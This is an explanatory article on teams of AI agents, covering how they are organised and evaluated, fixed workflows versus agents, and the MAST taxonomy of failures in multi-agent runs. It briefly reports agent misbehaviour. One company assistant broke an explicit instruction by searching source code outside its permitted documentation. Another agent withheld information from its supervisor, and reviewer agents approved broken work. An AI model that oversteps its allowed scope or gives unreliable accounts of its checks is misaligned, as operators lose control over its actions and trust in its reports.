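# Teams of AI agents on open-ended tasks: coordination, evaluation and reliability

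## What are multi-agent systems and open-ended tasks?

A multi-agent system, often called a team, consists of two or more AI agents that work on one task and affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment. Each agent is built on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers use teams mostly for work that is too broad for one agent, such as research across many sources or large programming projects.

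### From a language model to an agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, the family of models made by the AI company Anthropic, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Tokens measure both cost and the size of the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the newer Claude models of mid-2026 and 200,000 for older ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller window holds about 700,000 characters, or one long novel. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

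A language model by itself only produces text. To search the web or edit a file, it writes a tool call, a short block of structured text containing the tool's name and inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then writes another call or finishes. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in this loop, choosing its next action each time.

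*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes the loop as three equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which at the start contains only the task. The model picks an action from the history, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ). The software then appends the pair to the history, *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and the next step begins. In the paper's example, the action is a search for "pandas" and the observation is that the search found five files. The history grows with every step, and when it reaches the limit of the context window, the software has to cut something.

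*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows by the model's freedom to choose its next action. A workflow follows a hardcoded control path, meaning that program code fixes the order of steps before the task begins. For example, one call to the model writes marketing copy and a second call translates it.

A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. It is distinct from the outcome, which is what the agent achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The trace may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

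### Four ways to connect a team

An agent that drafts, criticises and rewrites its own answer is still a single agent. Kim and colleagues count it as one because everything happens in one loop with one history. A team has several histories. This is central to the definition in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, in which agents have separate conversation contexts and code coordinates them. One agent can read forty pages about a company without filling another agent's context window, but the second agent receives only what the first passes on from those pages.

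A team's topology, meaning which agents can message which others, partly determines how much agents pass on and to whom. Kim and colleagues distinguish four topologies.

| Topology | Who can send messages to whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to a final collecting step; the agents have no contact with each other | Three agents look for security holes in the same program, and a script joins their reports |
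| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent | An orchestrator has one subagent check a code change for security flaws and another check its tests, then writes a single review |
| Decentralised | Every agent can reach every other | Several agents debate the cause of a bug over a few rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent, and some subagents can also reach each other | A lead agent hands out the parts of a new feature, and the agents building the web page and the database settle the details between themselves |

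The orchestrator divides the task among the other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. A centralised team of *n* agents has *n* − 1 lines of contact, while a fully decentralised team has one for each pair of agents, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With five agents, that is 4 lines in a centralised team and 10 in a decentralised one. With sixteen agents, it is 15 and 120.

The independent topology is barely a team, because its agents never affect one another. Kim and colleagues included it for their experiment. The step that collects the agents' outputs joins them end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so any advantage over a single agent must come from making several attempts in parallel.

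Other researchers use the same labels slightly differently, which matters when comparing results. *Agents that Matter* (2026) adopts the four topologies, but its independent system returns the first attempt that succeeds, and its hybrid links every subagent to every other, whereas Kim and colleagues allow only limited contact. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a different division: layered, centralised, decentralised and shared message pool. Working systems also mix patterns. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a common mixture in which an orchestrator runs the overall task while the agents on one part of it read from and write to a shared store of findings.

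### Passing messages and deciding who does what

Communication means passing messages between agents. Coordination means deciding who does what, in which order, and when the team stops. In a centralised team the two are easy to tell apart, because the orchestrator coordinates by dividing the task and the agents communicate by sending their findings back to it. In a decentralised team the two overlap. Kim and colleagues point out that a round of debate both spreads information and steers what the agents do next.

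A team of agents can coordinate with almost no communication. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes sixteen agents that wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) without an orchestrator or messages to each other. An agent claimed a task by placing a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Agents can also communicate a lot and still coordinate poorly. In early versions of Anthropic's research team, described below, agents distracted each other with constant updates.

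The compiler team is hard to classify. It is independent if judged only by its messages, but its agents built on each other's code for two weeks. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) offers a better test for such cases by looking at where decisions are made. A centralised team keeps planning, assignment, review and the merging of results in one controller, while a decentralised team leaves execution and local decisions to the agents doing the work. Carlini's team is clearly decentralised by that test.

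Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that comes close to a pure hybrid. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a lead agent creates tasks on a shared list and can assign them, but the other agents can also claim tasks themselves and write to each other directly. Agents can't claim a task until the work it depends on is complete.

### One request through Anthropic's Research system

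Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents, is a centralised team. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes how it handles a request from beginning to end. One of the company's test requests was to identify all the board members of the dozens of information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States.

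The request goes first to the team's orchestrator, a lead agent that plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. It saves the plan because the software cuts the context once it passes 200,000 tokens, and a lead agent that lost its plan halfway through the list might have no record of which companies it had already assigned.

The lead agent then uses a tool to create subagents. Each subagent starts with its own context window and instructions that cover its objective, the format for its answer, which tools and sources to use, and the limits of its task. For the board members, one subagent might take the chip makers and another the software companies. The lead agent decides how many subagents to create, using rules of thumb in its prompt. A simple fact calls for one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison for two to four subagents with ten to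 fifteen calls each, and complex research for more than ten subagents. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a line from the prompts Anthropic released that has the lead agent typically start three subagents at the same time.

The subagents search in parallel while the lead agent waits. Each subagent reads its results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query accordingly. It then returns a condensed finding, in this case a list of directors, so the company pages behind the list stay out of the lead agent's context window. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent could not redirect a subagent while it was working, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other. If one subagent found a page listing the boards of twenty companies assigned to the others, it could not share the page with them during that round.

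Once every subagent has reported, the lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If the lists for several companies are still missing, it can create new subagents or change its approach, and it repeats this process until it judges that it has what it needs. A citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong, and the user receives the cited report. Anthropic reported that the team found the correct answers to this request, while a single agent searching step by step did not. It also reported that such teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat.

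Citation always follows research, but the lead agent decides how many rounds to run, how many subagents to use, and what each subagent looks for.

### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended if its necessary steps depend on what the agent finds along the way and if it may have many acceptable results. The board-members request partly meets the first condition, because an agent has to look to find out where a company publishes its board and whether the page is up to date. It doesn't meet the second, because there is only one correct list on any given day.

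A survey of the companies that build AI agents is open-ended in two ways. The steps can't all be planned in advance, because one search may turn up an unexpected firm, which leads to its competitors. There is also no single right answer, since two analysts could write quite different reports that are both good. Experts may disagree on whether such a report is comprehensive, as Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluation, and the standard for a market survey differs from that for a scientific report. Finding out what a named company earned in the third quarter is not open-ended in either way, because the agent looks up one figure in a known place and a program can check the answer by exact match. Writing marketing copy and then translating it falls in between, because the two steps are known in advance but many different texts would be acceptable.

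Kim and colleagues define the first property formally and call tasks that have it "agentic". They compare the best average score a model can reach when it acts and reads the results with the best it can reach in a single pass without feedback. A task is agentic if the difference between the two scores, divided by the first, exceeds some threshold δ. If a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time with interaction and 6 per cent in a single pass, the value is 0.9, and nearly all of the success depends on feedback. A school mathematics problem that a model solves equally well in one pass scores zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the models available at the time, so a task that needs many steps now may need only one later.

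Their definition leaves out the second property. The six benchmarks in their study, which include repairing real software and finding facts scattered across websites, all require many steps, but each has a fixed criterion of success. Results from such tests are good evidence about how teams handle unpredictable steps, but weaker evidence about surveys and literature reviews, where people can reasonably differ over what a good result is.

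Anthropic listed three difficulties for teams of agents on open-ended tasks: coordination, evaluation and reliability. The agents have to work together so that their parts cover the whole task, fit each other and do not repeat the same search. Evaluators have to judge the result without an answer key or a list of correct steps, since one agent may consult three sources and another ten, and both may be right. The team also has to produce a dependable result each time, although a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent.

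## Why can the steps of an open-ended task not be fixed in advance?

In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, whose steps are set in code, from agents. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where they behave predictably, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. It also advised developers to start with the simplest arrangement that works, which is often a single call to the model.

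A workflow can leave many decisions to the model. In a routing workflow, the model sorts each customer's message into a category, such as refund request or technical question, and code sends the message down the branch for that category. Anthropic even uses the term "workflow" for a system in which a central model invents subtasks, hands them to workers and combines the results. Six months later, the company described its Research feature, which has much the same structure, as a team of agents. "Workflow" and "agent" are therefore two ends of a scale, and asking which decisions the code makes and which the model makes is more informative than asking which label applies.

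### The argument from branching

Anthropic argued against using workflows for research in June 2025: "You can't hardcode a fixed path for exploring complex topics". The argument has three premises: the agent has to look for information it doesn't have at the start, what it finds changes the best next step, and the possible sequences of steps multiply too quickly for anyone to write them all down.

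An agent asked to explain why a company's sales fell in March might run a series of searches, each of which supports the current explanation, contradicts it or finds nothing. If each of these results requires a different next search, there are 3 possible paths after one search, 9 after two and 3⁸ = 6,561 after eight. A developer who wanted a separate instruction for every situation in which the agent chooses one of the eight searches would have to write 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 2,187 = 3,280 of them. With ten possible results per search, there would be 100 million paths after eight searches.

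A program doesn't need a separate instruction for each path, so a large number of paths doesn't by itself rule out programming the responses in advance. Three rules inside a loop can produce all 6,561 paths: if the search supports the explanation, look for the size of the effect; if it contradicts the explanation, take the next one on the list; if it finds nothing, rephrase the query. The number of paths becomes a problem for the programmer only when the right response depends on the whole history of findings and no short summary of that history is enough to choose it.

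Hidden information isn't enough either. A company's third-quarter earnings are unknown at the start, but the place to look them up isn't.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a finding changes only a detail of the next step, such as the name of the file to open, and a fixed step can leave a blank for that detail. In the strong version, a finding requires a kind of step the developer never thought of. If the fall in sales turns out to be an accounting error, someone should check the ledger, but none of the three search rules covers ledgers. Adding branches doesn't solve this, because a developer has to anticipate a finding to write a branch for it.

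*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into three types. An EXECUTE step is ordinary code. In a DECIDE step, a model chooses from a set of answers that the system can list, and any answer outside the set stops the run with an error. A GENERATE step produces something whose possible values nobody can list, such as free text. Developers can put all three types into a fixed workflow as long as they know the order of the steps. A task becomes hard to fix in advance when choosing the next step is itself a GENERATE step.

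### A formal test for tasks that need interaction

The measure by which Kim and colleagues call a task agentic, the share of success that depends on feedback, captures part of this argument. In full, the condition is

(*A* − *B*) / *A* > δ, where *A* = max over π of E[*R*(τ)] and *B* = max over *g* of E[*R*(*g*(*x*))].

*x* is one instance of the task, such as a bug report, and *g* is any function that turns *x* into an answer in a single pass of the model. A policy π is a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far, and τ is the sequence of actions and observations that results from running it. *R* measures success, and E is the average over instances and chance events in the environment. "Max" means the best policy or function available. The threshold δ depends on the task.

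The value can change with the model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (August 2026) reports scores for two models, both trained to work in an agent loop, on writing single methods, which are small named pieces of a program. The larger model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, scored 66.57 when it answered directly. In an agent loop, it scored 39.62 with a limit of ten steps and 63.51 with a limit of 75. If we use these results in place of the best possible ones, the value is (63.51 − 66.57) / 63.51, or about −0.05, so the task isn't agentic for that model. The smaller model, SWE-agent-LM-7B, scored 24.51 in the ten-step loop and 5.85 when it answered directly, which gives 0.76. Its low direct score may be due as much to its training in the loop's format as to the difficulty of the task.

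Because *B* comes from a single pass, the test doesn't compare agents with workflows. A fixed pipeline that runs a program's tests and keeps whichever repair passes also gets feedback from its environment, though the model never chooses the next step. The test would measure whether the steps can be fixed in advance only if *B* were the best score of any predetermined sequence, including those with many model calls. Software repair meets the condition set by Kim and colleagues, but for a time a predetermined sequence was among the best ways to do it.

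### Fixed pipelines against agents

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that repairs software in a fixed sequence of steps. The model first reads the bug report and the names of all the project's files, and lists the files that look suspicious. A search by textual similarity adds others. From an outline of those files, the model picks out functions, and from the full code of those functions, it picks the places to edit. It then writes several candidate repairs, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. The software runs the tests, ranks the repairs and submits the top one.

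The system fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, for $0.70 per bug. No open-source agent did better at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that the agents of 2024 were easily confused by the number of possible actions, could take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, and carried an early mistake into every later decision. Their pipeline worked because the same sequence of locating, repairing and checking suits most bugs, even though the file the model reads and what it writes there change with each bug. This variation within a fixed sequence is the weak version of the second premise.

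Agents have since become much better at this work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 bugs that people have checked. Agentless fixed 38.8 per cent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 42.0 per cent with DeepSeek V3. An agent called SWE-agent fixed 23.2 per cent with GPT-4o. In a minimal agent loop, the later DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 70.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 82.0 per cent. No model newer than GPT-4o appears in both a fixed pipeline and an agent loop, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them choose their steps.

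In two comparisons from February 2026 that held the model constant, the agent did better overall. *OmniCode* (2026) compares SWE-agent with Aider, which follows a pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. SWE-agent did better in most programming languages and on most kinds of task, but Aider stayed competitive on simpler ones that needed less trial and error. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), Qwen3-Coder succeeded more often at repairing research code as an agent than when it received the code and the full context in a prompt.

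The opposite result comes from Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. Over about six weeks they built fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and planning. They then gave the same tools to an agent loop that planned its own steps, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model throughout. The fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, though some tasks went the other way. Four of the results, with scores from 0 to 1 and costs per 100 examples, were:

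| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | One call without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 0.75, $0.12 | 0.32, $0.95 | 0.62, $0.14 |
| Medical tasks (MedAgentBench) | 0.87, $0.64 | 0.69, $0.65 | 0.00, $0.22 |
| Working out dates | 0.84, $0.28 | 0.93, $0.99 | 0.52, $0.10 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63, $0.21 | 0.72, $0.54 | 0.93, $0.05 |

The formal test can give a task the highest possible value even when a fixed workflow beats the agent, as the medical row shows. A single call scored zero on that task, so its value is 1. The task needs interaction with its environment but doesn't need a model to plan that interaction.

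These studies probably differ in how much a developer can learn from examples. Kumar and colleagues tuned each workflow on a development set, and questions about financial reports require much the same steps. But someone debugging an unfamiliar program has to run it, watch it fail and decide what to try next. Searching a collection of documents seems to fall between the two. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared fixed and agent-led retrieval and found neither better overall. The agent was better at rewording queries to suit the documents but worse at picking the most useful documents from the results, and it cost up to 3.6 times as much. None of these experiments involved a market survey or a literature review, so the case for using agents there still rests largely on the argument about unlisted findings and on the experience of companies such as Anthropic.

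An agent may also need the freedom to choose its own steps only until it has found steps that work. García-Carrasco and colleagues had an agent carry out everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the rest. A second agent, the compiler, turned the records of successful runs into a fixed workflow without being given a description of the task. The workflows solved every new instance of the same requests, and each run cost 98 times less and was 76 times faster than a run by the agent. For one kind of request, the workflow needed no model. Compiling cost about as much as 31 to 50 agent runs, so it saves money on a request that users repeat every week but not on a single market survey.

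### A fixed outline with free choice inside it

Most companies that use agents avoid both extremes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 development teams interviewed between April and November 2025 used predefined workflows. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but the agent decides how to complete each part. In the accompanying survey, 68 per cent of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Many participants came through the researchers' own professional networks, and the models they used, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well behind the best. The teams also said they deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, so the popularity of workflows in 2025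 isn't evidence that workflows produced better answers.

Steps are easiest to fix in advance when part of the task is mechanical. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes a system that models debris flows, which are fast landslides of mud and rock. Given valid input, the simulation programs always run in the same order, so ordinary code runs them. Agents prepare the input and process the results, because those steps vary with the request.

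Anthropic's Research feature follows a fixed outer loop of planning, searching and deciding whether the findings are enough, then adds citations at the end. Within the loop, the lead agent originally had too much freedom to decide how much effort to spend. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much work a question deserves, so it added rules of thumb to the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes three to ten tool calls, and a direct comparison takes 20 to 60 in total.

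Limits in a prompt are advice, and a model can ignore them or misjudge how hard a question is. They work alongside stopping conditions in code, such as a maximum number of turns, which end a run whatever the model decides. Code can't easily tell a simple question from a hard one in advance, so its limit has to be high enough for the hardest request. By itself, that limit would do little to stop a team from running fifty searches to find a date of birth.

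### Orchestration code written by the model

Since May 2026, Claude Code has offered another way to divide control. The model reads the request and writes a program to direct the subagents, and ordinary software then runs the program. Anthropic calls such a program a dynamic workflow. As in any workflow, the steps are in code, but the model writes the code after reading the request, so it can be specific to that task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) contrasts this with workflows that developers write beforehand, which have to cover every edge case and tend to become generic.

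Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a short example in which a user wants to find missing login checks in part of a web application. The model writes a script that has one subagent list the relevant files, starts another subagent for each file, and collects their reports. The model can write this script without knowing how many files there are, because a loop handles any number of them. Other scripts repeat a search until two rounds in a row find nothing new. These are the loops that weakened the branching argument above, except that now the model writes them.

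Moving the plan into code also protects it from the model's lapses. When the plan and the work share a context window, Claude sometimes stops early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, or loses part of the original instructions when the software summarises a long conversation. A loop in code goes through all 50 items, and the intermediate results stay out of the main agent's context window. The largest case in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Jarred Sumner used a series of workflows with hundreds of agents and produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. The new version passed 99.8 per cent of the existing tests, though it wasn't yet in production when Anthropic published the account.

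Bun's tests and old code gave the agents an unusually clear target. In a less certain project, a script written at the start can turn up something the model didn't anticipate. Claude Code deals with this partly by writing several scripts in succession, for instance one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Each script runs as written, but the model can revise the plan between scripts.

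Whether a model should write the orchestration depends heavily on the model. *OOPMAS* (2026) presents a system that writes new agents and a new workflow for every question, and compares it with AFlow, which searches for one good workflow beforehand and uses it for every question. With GPT-5-nano, a small model, the new system scored 51.0 per cent against AFlow's 65.4, because the model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, it scored 92.4 per cent, about 27 points more than AFlow.

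### The cost of a path that nobody has tested

Developers can test each step of a fixed workflow on sample inputs before release. They can't test an agent's path this way, because the model chooses it during the run. In the sales example, a hundred test runs would cover at most 1.5 per cent of the 6,561 paths, and a run that passed might go differently the next time. Developers can still measure how often an agent succeeds, but they learn much less about the steps it will take.

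*Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 2)*, a programmer's 2025 blog post, describes a company's chat assistant, built on Anthropic's Sonnet model, that was instructed to answer questions only from certain documentation pages. It once gave advice that wasn't in the documentation. The programmer assumed that the model had made it up, but the record showed that it had searched the company's source code, found the feature and worked out a correct answer. The answer helped the user, but the assistant had broken an explicit rule by taking steps that no one had designed. A test of whether it quoted the documentation correctly would not have revealed that it could do this.

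Fixed workflows are easier to examine. Those compiled by García-Carrasco and colleagues show every operation, every decision and the branch that follows each answer, so a reviewer can forbid a step before the workflow runs. A reviewed workflow may still be wrong, however. Model-written scripts offer part of this advantage. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and the script for approval, but the script specifies only which subagents will start and with what instructions, not how they will use their tools.

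The cost is also harder to predict. Claude Code warns the user when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, and by default it stops at 1,000 agents in total. The developers Pan and colleagues interviewed used restrictions that limit the damage from a bad path even if nobody foresaw it. Some let their agents read but not change anything, and others required a person to approve critical steps. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a predefined structure, and only in a sandbox, a closed environment where automatic checks examined the agent's work before it could reach the live system.

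## What goes wrong in multi-agent systems, and how often?

Developers can't test every path a team might take, so most of what they know about failures comes from reading traces after the run. The best-known collection, from the University of California, Berkeley, appears in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are ready-made software packages for building teams of agents. The frameworks failed at between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks, but they can't be ranked by these rates because they didn't all attempt the same tasks.

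The researchers drew up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to describe what happened during the run, which a failure rate doesn't show. It lists and defines 14 failure modes.

### How the researchers built and tested the list

Expert annotators started with 150 traces, described what had gone wrong in their own words and then grouped similar descriptions. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes from five frameworks. To reach the final 14, annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions they had understood differently.

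The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their actual rates. Suppose two people read 100 traces and each marks a certain failure in 10 of them. By chance, they would both mark about 1 trace and both leave about 81 unmarked, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. If they agree on 96 traces, κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Berkeley annotators reached 0.88.

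Reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so an LLM judge (a language model that grades or labels other models' output) did most of the labelling. The judge, OpenAI's o1, received the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the human annotators' 94 per cent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance agreement would be about 74 per cent, because most traces don't contain most of the modes. The labels are good enough for a broad picture but give weak support for the counts of the rarest modes, which a few false alarms could double.

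### The fourteen failure modes

The shares below come from the latest version of the study, from October 2025.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | Agents needlessly repeat a step they have completed | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a requirement in the request | 11.8% |
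| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
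| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has something others need and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | Someone checks the work, but the check is wrong | 9.1% |
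| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks some or all of the work | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |

These percentages are shares of all the failures the annotators and the judge recorded, so they add up to 100 per cent. Because a single run can contain several failures, the 15.7 per cent for step repetition doesn't mean that teams repeat steps in 15.7 per cent of runs. The four most common modes account for just over half of all recorded failures.

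Many articles give 42 per cent for the first group and 37 per cent for the second, misalignment between agents. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study, which called the first group "specification issues". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, still quoted them in July 2026. The groups rank in the same order in both versions, but the second group's share is now below a third.

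ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, provides an example from the first group. A user asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation, such as "Ke8" for moving the king. The agents wrote a game that may have been playable but didn't meet this requirement, because it accepts the coordinates of squares instead.

The example of withheld information, the rarest failure mode in the table, comes from a team working in simulated phone apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which gave the phone number as the correct username, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor about the required format. The supervisor didn't ask why the login had failed, and the team never completed the task. Telling the supervisor which username to use would probably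 have fixed the problem.

This example also shows how hard it is to separate the failure modes. The phone agent withheld information and acted against what it had just read, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. A label describes something visible in the trace, but finding the agent and step that caused the failure is a separate problem with its own methods.

The researchers' example of a verification failure is a chess program that ChatDev's agents reviewed. The agents checked that the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess, and the program had errors that appeared only in use. A diagram of the team's structure would have looked reassuring because it included a review stage.

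### Which failures need more than one agent?

The largest failure mode in the group called "misalignment between agents" is a mismatch between reasoning and action, which can occur in a single agent. Excluding it reduces the group's share of failures from 32.3 to about 19 per cent. Step repetition, the most common failure mode overall, can also occur in a single agent.

Single agents also make these mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe tests in which web-browsing agents succeeded on 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks, but on fewer than 10 per cent when the same tasks came inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. Mostly they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, which would count as task derailment and step repetition in MAST. Programming agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated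 tool calls that had already failed. In another experiment in the review, models received requests that lacked a necessary detail, such as a value for a tool's input. They tended to invent a plausible value when they should have asked the user, so single agents can fail to ask for clarification too.

Judging by the table's definitions alone, only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input strictly require a second agent. Together they make up 2.75 per cent of recorded failures. Disobeying a role and resetting a conversation also apply mostly to teams, and including them brings the total to about 6.5 per cent.

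That total underestimates the harm done by working in a team, because a failure mode that can occur in a single agent may still be caused by how agents interact. Two agents might carry out the same step because neither knows what the other has done, or a conversation might run on because each agent is waiting for the other to end it. Verification failures are harder to attribute to teamwork. Developers often add a reviewing agent to catch mistakes, so when the reviewer approves bad work, the team has done extra work without the intended benefit, but a lone agent without a reviewer might have made the same mistake.

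To tell which failures come from teamwork and which come from the model itself, researchers would have to run a single agent with the same model on the same tasks and label its traces the same way. The Berkeley data contain only teams, so they support the claim that teams often repeat steps and check their work badly, but not the stronger claim that a third of failures happen because agents misunderstand each other.

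### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

If poor organisation causes the failures, reorganising the team should reduce them. Cemri and colleagues tried this on ChatDev, keeping the same underlying model. They first changed the role descriptions so that only a senior agent, such as the one playing the chief executive, could end a conversation. The second change was to the order of work. The team had originally gone through its stages once, but now it kept revising the program until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with all the review comments, or the team reached a maximum number of rounds.

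| Version of ChatDev | Success on 32 programming tasks | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role descriptions | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New order of work | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The gains on the first set of tasks, 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, are encouraging but small in absolute terms, though they are often quoted as evidence that better design matters more than a better model. With 32 tasks, the three success rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 working programs, so the better of the two changes produced five more. In the most favourable case, the revised team solved the original eight tasks and five others. If luck alone decided which team solved each of those five, the same team would solve all of them about one time in sixteen.

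ChatDev's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, hardly changed. ChatDev already solved nine in ten of the exercises, which left little room for improvement and suggests that how the team is organised matters less when the task is easy.

Even the best version failed at 19 of the 32 tasks. The new rule about who may end a conversation can stop a team from finishing too early, and the added round of review gives it more chances to find a fault, but neither change helps a reviewer that doesn't know what to look for. If the reviewing agent only checks that a chess program compiles, it can approve a broken game even after five checks. The researchers concluded that the failures need more sophisticated solutions than these.

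### How far the figures apply to newer models

The agents in the Berkeley study ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with older open models such as Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all of which are now far behind the best models. Most of the tasks were short programming or mathematics problems, so a team that spends hours on a market survey might have a quite different mix of failures. Longer work gives agents more opportunities to lose track of the task.

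There is some evidence on later models. In January 2026, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was again the most common failure for every model, with 36 instances for Gemini 3 Flash and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification was the mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones:

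| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap probably comes from how the label is defined. When an agent checks a wrong answer and accepts it, the check is incorrect by definition, but an equally careless check of a right answer may go unnoticed. The right-hand column is therefore more informative. With GPT-OSS-120B, half of the successful runs contained a faulty check, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the process was sound. The most common failure isn't necessarily the most damaging. An agent that searches for the same page twice wastes tokens, which is less serious than approving a wrong diagnosis.

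### What happens in a failed debate

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) tracks how a team's answer changes from one exchange to the next, which the MAST labels don't do. It studies debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's.

Most of the debates followed the same procedure. In the first round, every agent gave an answer and a confidence score without seeing the others' responses. In later rounds, each agent saw the others' previous answers, scores and explanations. The debate ended when the agents agreed or after at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer from what they had written. Some teams also had a supervisor that could ask questions and give guidance. Programming teams wrote and reviewed code over several rounds.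 The teams usually had three, five or seven agents. The questions came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge.

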